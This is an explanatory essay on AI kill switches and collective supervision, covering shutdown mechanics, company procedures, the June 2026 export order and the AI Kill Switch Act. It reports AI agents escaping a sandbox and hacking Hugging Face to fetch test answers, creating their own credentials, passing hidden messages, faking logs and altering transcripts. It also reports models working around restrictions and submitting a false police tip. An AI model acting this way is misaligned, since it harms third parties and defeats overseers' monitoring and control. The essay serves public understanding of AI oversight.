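# Collective supervision and an off switch for advanced AI

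## What an off switch and collective supervision mean for AI

An off switch for artificial intelligence (AI) is the combination of technical means, legal authority and decision procedure that people need to stop an AI system or AI development. Collective supervision is oversight in which several parties share information about an AI system and the power to restrain it. Emergency stops are routine in heavy industry. In refineries and chemical plants, for example, safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). Lawmakers now want an equivalent for AI, which they usually call a "kill switch".

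Calls for an AI off switch grew louder in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI progress needed to slow. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), asked several researchers why nobody had built one. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, answered that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". The reasons have to do with what an AI system consists of and where it runs.

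### How developers make a model, and where it runs

Programmers write traditional software line by line and can understand every part. To build a modern AI system, a developer instead sets up a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, and trains it through an enormous amount of trial and error, in which each round nudges the numbers towards better results. The numbers that result from this training are the model weights. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee on 26 November 2025 that the creators of such systems have little insight into what goes on inside them (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2025). An engineer who notices a dangerous behaviour usually cannot find the faulty line and delete it, so an emergency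 measure has to restrict the model from outside or stop it altogether.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. Chips load the model's weights, take in a request and calculate a reply. This takes far less compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips) than training the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a system could run in many more places than could have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made significant gains by letting systems use more compute on intermediate steps before a final answer. Using a model's full ability may therefore take more chips than producing a bare reply.

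The developer of a popular model runs many identical copies of it, each spread over several chips, often in several data centres and partly on cloud companies' machines. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), this is why the model can't be shut down from a single place.

Who holds the weights matters even more than where the chips are. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. An agent is a model inside a program that calls it repeatedly, passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. The program may run on a customer's computer while the model runs in the developer's data centre, and the agent's actions may affect the website of a third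 party who has no contract with either.

### Four things to stop

People who ask for an off switch may have any of four targets in mind, and different parties have the power to reach each one.

The smallest target for an off switch is one running system, such as a misbehaving agent. Whoever controls the machine can stop it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Business customers can sometimes stop a system too. MuleSoft, a software company that is part of Salesforce, has a product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

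A larger step is to withdraw a model from all users. The developer of a closed model can do this if every copy runs on its own servers or on those of partners that follow its instructions. Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline this way after the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026. In *AI is already too powerful*, the Democratic congressman Lieu (2026) cites this episode in support of new legislation. But a withdrawn model may still run inside the company. Lieu also describes how an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, got out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a large AI development platform, to fetch the answers. Because the test was internal, cutting off OpenAI's customers would not have stopped the model. OpenAI instead paused inference in its research clusters for runs in which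 frontier models, the most capable of their time, could execute code.

A training run is another separate target. Engineers save the model's weights at intervals, so the developer can interrupt a run at will and later resume from the last save. TechSpot reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Outsiders are less able to stop a run, since they may not know it exists. Finished models keep running during a pause in training.

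The largest target for an off switch is a whole line of development across companies, such as all work towards systems that exceed humans at every mental task. Nobody can stop that today. Bourgon told the Canadian committee that one developer slowing down does not keep others from building the dangerous system. According to Bourgon, the specialised chips and enormous data centres that such work requires could be controlled. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* likewise treats compute as the input to control, much as governments controlled uranium.

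### Means, authority and procedure

When a committee member asked about the "off-switch" in MIRI's proposal, Bourgon said it meant "having the technical, institutional and legal capability" to impose strict restrictions on the development, deployment and spread of the most powerful general systems, if the political will existed. It would not shut down all AI development. Bourgon said "we're not there yet" on the ability to make, verify and enforce such agreements.

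Bourgon had the largest of the four targets in mind, but the definition applies to any off switch. It has three parts: the technical means to stop, the legal authority to order a stop, and an institution with a procedure for deciding. The definition rightly excludes political will, because a party may have a working switch and choose not to use it. Vermeer expects companies to make that choice. He told Hall that their incentives are "just not aligned" with pulling the switch.

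Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, makes a similar argument about individual companies. Kahana describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system once people judge its behaviour unstable. In Kahana's view, this depends on policies set in advance, and companies without the right ones "have no prayer". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, would drop the switch metaphor, arguing that it reduces a web of interconnected technologies to a single object. That objection is fair against a literal button, but it has less force against Bourgon's or Kahana's version, in which the button is a small part of the whole.

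An off switch can fail if one of its parts is missing. Suppose a government with clear authority and a sound procedure ordered a utility to cut a data centre's electricity. The order would be valid, but the model would keep running if the data centre switched to backup power. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running this way.

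The same researchers construct a hypothetical scenario in which the missing part is authority. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed weights, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in another company's data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring does not detect the intrusions. The developer has no operational control over the agent or its hardware. The data centre's operator can disconnect the machines but may be unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time. The scenario shows that a developer may be unable to stop a model even when its weights are closed.

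Procedure is easier to overlook, because a switch may still work without one. The directive of June 2026 had means and authority behind it, and the models did go offline. But Lieu complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users around the world. Lieu has an interest in this diagnosis, having promoted a bill that would supply both, but the gap is real. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds the same gap in the new proposals, which leave unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

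In a faster emergency, nothing could be stopped at all if there is no procedure. Nitzberg notes that people would have to decide when to pull the lever, potentially before they have all the information. A rule made in advance can settle what happens while they are unsure. Under OpenAI's revised procedure, as Axios describes it, an automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An order from outside the company needs more preparation. Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials establish where an incident originates, the least disruptive measure that will end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

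### How hard a stop, and in whose hands

A hard off switch stops a system completely and at once. A graduated response starts with throttling or restricting a model and ends with full shutdown. Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, lists such measures, including moving to a backup system or an earlier version.

How complete a stop is and how far it reaches are separate matters. Ending one agent's session is a hard stop that hardly anyone notices, while halving a model's speed for every customer is a mild measure with a very wide reach. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops cause more collateral damage, and contrast cutting power to a single chip with cutting it to a data centre. Objections to worldwide shutdowns therefore don't necessarily apply to hard stops for single agents. A gentler measure is also not always safer, because a throttled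 system keeps running while its supervisors consider a stronger measure.

The other choice is who supervises. A developer can monitor its own models and decide alone when to stop them, or a single regulator outside the company can give the order. Collective supervision divides both knowledge about the models and the power to stop them, while many arrangements with several participants divide only one of these. The research non-profit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities, Axios reports. An outside tester like this gains information but no power to halt a model. A cloud company that disconnects servers on a customer's instructions can stop a model but may not know the reason. Lieu's bill also falls short of collective supervision, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult two other officials but give the order alone.

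### Four cases

A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is technically easy to shut off. One company holds the weights and controls the software that sends requests to machines, so it can close an account, cut off all users or end inference entirely with a central instruction, without unplugging each machine. The same company also has the authority to order a shutdown and writes the procedure for it, so the public depends on the company's willingness to lose ground to competitors and disrupt its own operations.

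Stopping inference prevents an agent that acts on outside websites from taking its next action, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. Lieu recounts that in April 2026 an agent deleted a software company's entire production database, which stopping the agent afterwards would not have restored. Messages already sent and programs already installed elsewhere also remain. The operator must also revoke the agent's credentials, and Colgan and colleagues warn that the agent may hold some that no human knows about. Kahana's plural "actions" describes the task better than "switch" does, because the developer, the operator and the owners of the affected sites may all have to do something.

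A developer's off switch can shut down every copy of a model the company runs, but not a copy running on stolen weights. Defenders can still isolate the stolen copy or cut its power, Vermeer says, if they know where it is running, but inference needs only modest resources, which makes the copy easier to hide. If it runs abroad, they also need another government's help. Withholding a keep-alive signal, which chips would have to receive at intervals to keep working, might stop such a copy, but only on chips that have the mechanism. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

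A published open-weight model is harder still to shut down, because its copies are lawful and may be anywhere. A hosting company can stop the copies on its own servers, and users can switch off their own, but no one can withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the safeguards fail). Open-weight models also limit what an off switch for closed models can achieve. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, withdrawing a closed model keeps its abilities out of general circulation for some months. To keep an open-weight model out of circulation, someone would have to act before publication, while the developer still controls every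 copy.

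## How a company stops its own model

When a developer shuts down a closed model on its own machines, stopping the model's output is usually the quickest step. The developer also has to undo what the model has set up, keep the evidence and help customers who rely on the service. OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented, because the company published a technical report and members of Congress then questioned its account.

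### The steps of a shutdown

The developer first ends inference by having its software stop sending requests to the model and cancel running jobs. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity tests in which its agents had misbehaved, and the next day it blocked any more such tests from starting. Without a block, an employee or an automatic scheduler could launch the same job again.

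Accounts and credentials come next, because they remain valid after the model stops. OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts for themselves. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 of these and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to leave each other messages. A developer can't revoke credentials that belong to someone else, so it has to warn the owners. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it.

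Cutting network access contains whatever the earlier steps missed. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from jobs in the affected research environment and removed the internal software server through which agents had reached the internet. This also stops legitimate research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to determine which could safely resume.

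If the developer controls the servers, cutting their power may also be enough, as Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall. But a power cut stops every other job on those machines and erases any evidence in their working memory. A developer therefore has good reason to try the other steps first, unless the model has taken over the software that would carry them out.

Engineers also have to restrict access to the weights. A research model may exist in many saved versions, and someone could start any of them again. OpenAI's staff reported that all jobs using the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July the company shut down one more version, which had seen little use. Although OpenAI held every copy, it took ten days from the alert to shut this one down. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys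 that protect them. Deleting the weights would have ruled out a restart, but investigators may need to run a model again to learn why it acted as it did.

A developer needs to preserve files from an incident and keep logs that the model can't write to. Among files that OpenAI had preserved from an outside account, staff found Hugging Face credentials, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. The model may also have tampered with the record. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Sam Altman that outside investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts.

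OpenAI's July shutdown didn't interrupt service for any customers because the models were running in internal tests. If a developer withdraws a public model, a bank or hospital whose software uses it must switch to something else, perhaps an earlier version, another company's model or a manual procedure. The developer can keep an older version ready and rehearse the switch with its customers, but that version is no use as a backup if it has the same fault that prompted the shutdown. If no backup is ready, fear of an outage becomes a reason to delay the shutdown.

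### Detecting, deciding and executing

The time a company takes to stop a model is the time it takes for staff or software to detect the behaviour, for someone to decide that it warrants a stop, and for the stop to take effect. In the July incident, most of the delay came from the first two steps.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards and ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal server in May, and one of them reached the internet through that server on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a later alarm did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

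That alarm was the second of two. The first came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal server, the second alert led staff to take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and fix the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

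Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests. That is true of the researchers, but the security staff did receive alerts, and Casar complains that the tests continued after both alerts. OpenAI was able to stop the run on 27 June, but the people on call to make that decision judged a stop unnecessary, and a faster switch would not have changed their judgement.

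OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, six days after the main intrusion had ended. That was too late to help Hugging Face, but it did help OpenAI, whose own research systems the agents were by then attacking.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to the tests in question. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so the estimate probably overstates what a monitor would catch in an unfamiliar incident. There is also little outside evidence for checking the estimate. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Casar objects that the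 two organisations had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

Anthropic has had trouble with detection too. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, which Fortune reported in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

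An off switch could have done little to stop the tip, since submitting a web form takes moments. Only a restriction already in place would have prevented it. Earlier detection would still have helped by letting Anthropic warn the police and look for similar behaviour elsewhere. Detection may be getting more difficult. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

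On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem, with quick detection but a failed shutdown. An agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and asked an outside chatbot a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

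### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. TechSpot reports that the model involved will not resume training. OpenAI plans a new training run with more work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains them in detail, in Japanese. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. A sandbox limits what each model can access, a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) separates the job from the hardware, and a network boundary isolates the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these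 barriers by trying to escape. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job automatically.

OpenAI uses a central system called Control Room to halt research jobs. Control Room stops the model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It does this in the inference system, so the stop works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because the inference system checks whether a job has permission to run, then relies on that answer for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

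Control Room also fails safe. If it becomes unavailable, research jobs that use frontier models lose their output too. Researchers lose time whenever the controller breaks down, but an agent gains nothing by disabling it. This is a sensible precaution, given that agents overloaded an internal server in July.

The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to OpenAI's public products, and it isn't enough to judge how safely the company can use a model internally. Before a release, employees try the model in their everyday work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage the company relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's alignment, so if a stop came late, the model could do more damage than it could in a sealed research environment.

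The 35 seconds also exclude anything that happens before the order. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds make up about one per cent of the total. Two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false police tip. These figures come from different companies and measure different things, so the comparison is only illustrative. Still, an instant stop would have made almost no difference to the July break-in or the police tip.

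OpenAI also wants to shorten the human part. In August, Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, were among the members of Congress who wrote to the company about its security incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company had already described the plan in its August account of the incident: its monitoring would trigger a graduated response, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. Casar called the reply insufficient, mainly because OpenAI had not released the logs.

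An automatic stop removes the half hour of deliberation, but a false alarm would end legitimate work before anyone had looked at it. A company that has many false alarms will be tempted to make the trigger less sensitive. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used for the inference being monitored, although the share varies widely between jobs. To reduce this, simple detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

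The failure of 20 September came less than three weeks after the letter, and it is a good reason to keep a person ready to stop a run by hand. OpenAI is also preparing for cases where people don't act. Its technical report describes work on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period.

### Whether a company would use its switch

Vermeer doubts that companies would use an off switch even if it were easy to build, because shutting down a system would incur operational costs and put them at a disadvantage against competitors. The company that would bear these losses usually decides whether to shut the system down, but much of the harm from stopping it late may fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

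Events at OpenAI in 2026 only partly support this. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June fits Vermeer's account, but it fits equally well with OpenAI's explanation that the people responsible did not understand what they were seeing. After the break-in, the company did halt work at its own expense, first with the August pause in reinforcement learning and then again in September. In August it reported great cost and delays to its research. But both pauses came after an incident, when continuing had become riskier and harder to defend in public, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop on a warning alone, before any harm had occurred.

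Clear authority can help with this. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. The Next Web reported that month that he thought an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. An employee on call takes less personal risk in stopping a run if they are known to have the right to do so. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Such rules don't remove the company's commercial reasons for delay. Lieu's bill would go further by creating a legal duty to be able to shut a model down.

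At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model unless they could keep its risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reaffirmed the company's promises and pointed to its safety policy, first published in December 2023. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a top risk level called Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards as soon as a model in development reaches that level, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do, the company's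 leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The July incident tested this policy. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), specialists argued that the models involved may have reached a category for which OpenAI's own rules required a temporary pause in development. On 25 July, twelve days after the main intrusion ended, the company stopped all training and inference of the research model chiefly responsible. Casar asked how OpenAI had classified the models, when it had done so and who had decided, but had received no answer by 2 September. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened its monitoring. Such a threshold takes effect only once the company concludes that a model has reached it, so a slow or lenient classification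 can delay a promised pause.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, a run would stop by default if the evidence were missing, without anyone first having to prove that it was dangerous. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and says that the unexpected abilities of each new generation of models make it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

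## Government orders to shut a model down

Companies usually decide for themselves when to stop a model, but in June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to stop two. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it first obtained a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

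Lawmakers have since proposed laws for such emergencies. The most detailed, Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would fix several faults in the June order, but its emergency power probably would not have covered either the June case or the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with extra protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

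Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the call, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

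The two sides disagree about who was to blame. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A senior White House official, quoted in Politico and cited by IAPP, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have approved the model before 9 June and changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

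### An export law as an off switch

Commerce used an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

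Neither ground fits the order well. Earlier controls had dealt with a model's weights or source code, and this was apparently the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce also treated a customer's remote use of the model as an export, although three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had said that cloud software involves no export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

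The order's reach was also new. It turned a rule aimed at the intelligence services of certain countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order while it was still in force, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

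At first, outsiders could not easily check any of this. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it, or its legal basis, so the journal had to infer the likely statute from press reports.

The export law also made the shutdown much broader than the written order required. The reported terms did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to block everyone else. A narrower order is therefore useful only if the developer has already built a way to carry it out.

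### Did one jailbreak justify it?

Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled models on such grounds across the industry, no developer could release a new one.

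The argument depends on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one thing that its safeguards should block, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic, outside testers and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It relied on making jailbreaks difficult and detecting them quickly, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

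After two weeks of joint review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

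Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but its claims are specific, and outsiders with access to the other models could check them. If the claims are right, the order removed almost no hacking ability from the world. The comparison doesn't entirely answer the government's worry, though, because a flaw in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. The model underneath can do things that the weaker one cannot. Anthropic found that Amazon's technique unlocked none of those abilities, but officials had to judge on a Friday afternoon whether a variant might. They had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify an order.

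Anthropic is now drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. With a common scale, the two sides could have argued about the technique's score rather than only about Anthropic's good faith. But the companies writing the scale stand to lose revenue from a high score, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

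### Costs of the shutdown, and how it ended

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order left the company's other models available, so for many customers the loss was probably one of quality and convenience. Some businesses considered it more serious, as Legion's lawsuit shows.

Defenders lost a tool that was harder to replace. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did, and they lost access because of a jailbreak in Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the removal reduced the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos again, including US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department restored the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it knew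 who the users were.

Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Restricting this one ability ended the emergency, and the government could have asked for the same restriction on 12 June, in place of a withdrawal, if the classifier had existed. The classifier took more than two weeks to produce, which shows why a graduated response needs technical preparation as well as legal authority.

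When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models and to two weeks of close work with Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. This would tell another developer whose model raised similar fears little about what it had to do.

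Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for those criteria. Their letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions for Lutnick. They asked what evidence and technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested other models by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the fault, what would be required to restore access, and who would decide. Anyone writing an emergency procedure would need to answer most of these questions in advance.

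Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models so they can test the safeguards before a release. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump had already asked companies to give such access voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Developers now know what can happen to a company that falls out with the administration, so they may not feel free to refuse. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

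### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, on 23 July. Their bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

The House of Representatives bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. "Developed" may be broader than "trained", since developers also spend heavily on experiments and abandoned runs, and the bill does not settle whether these count. A company falls under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the model itself, so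 a large business that sells a product built on another firm's model could also qualify.

The revenue test has a gap. If "such technology" means a single model, a new release isn't covered, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable, for example, came out in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's large models, an established developer is covered at once, but a newcomer with one extremely capable model isn't covered until the calendar year after it earns $500 million. The secretary could close this gap, because the bill requires the department to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

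Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

None of these involves stopping a training run. Besides throttling, shutdown and the move to a backup, the bill's graduated response includes reducing a system's computing power, disabling one of its abilities and suspending it. According to the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the act would "authorize and establish" this framework, but under the bill's text the secretary only has to consider requiring it.

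An emergency order depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is an incident in which a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example of loss of control is a system obtaining its own weights without permission.

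The Next Web calls this bar high, at least on paper, and it is high for death and damage. But a system can lose control in the bill's sense without hurting anyone, and the text doesn't say how important the unintended goal must be. Read literally, the definition would cover a customer service agent that starts chasing good ratings instead of solving problems. The secretary would have to respond proportionately, which limits the action available in such a case, but would still have a great deal of discretion over when to step in.

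After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the secretary can order any of the four actions. In his August article, Lieu described the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill is looser, because an official who considered a shutdown proportionate would not have to try anything milder first.

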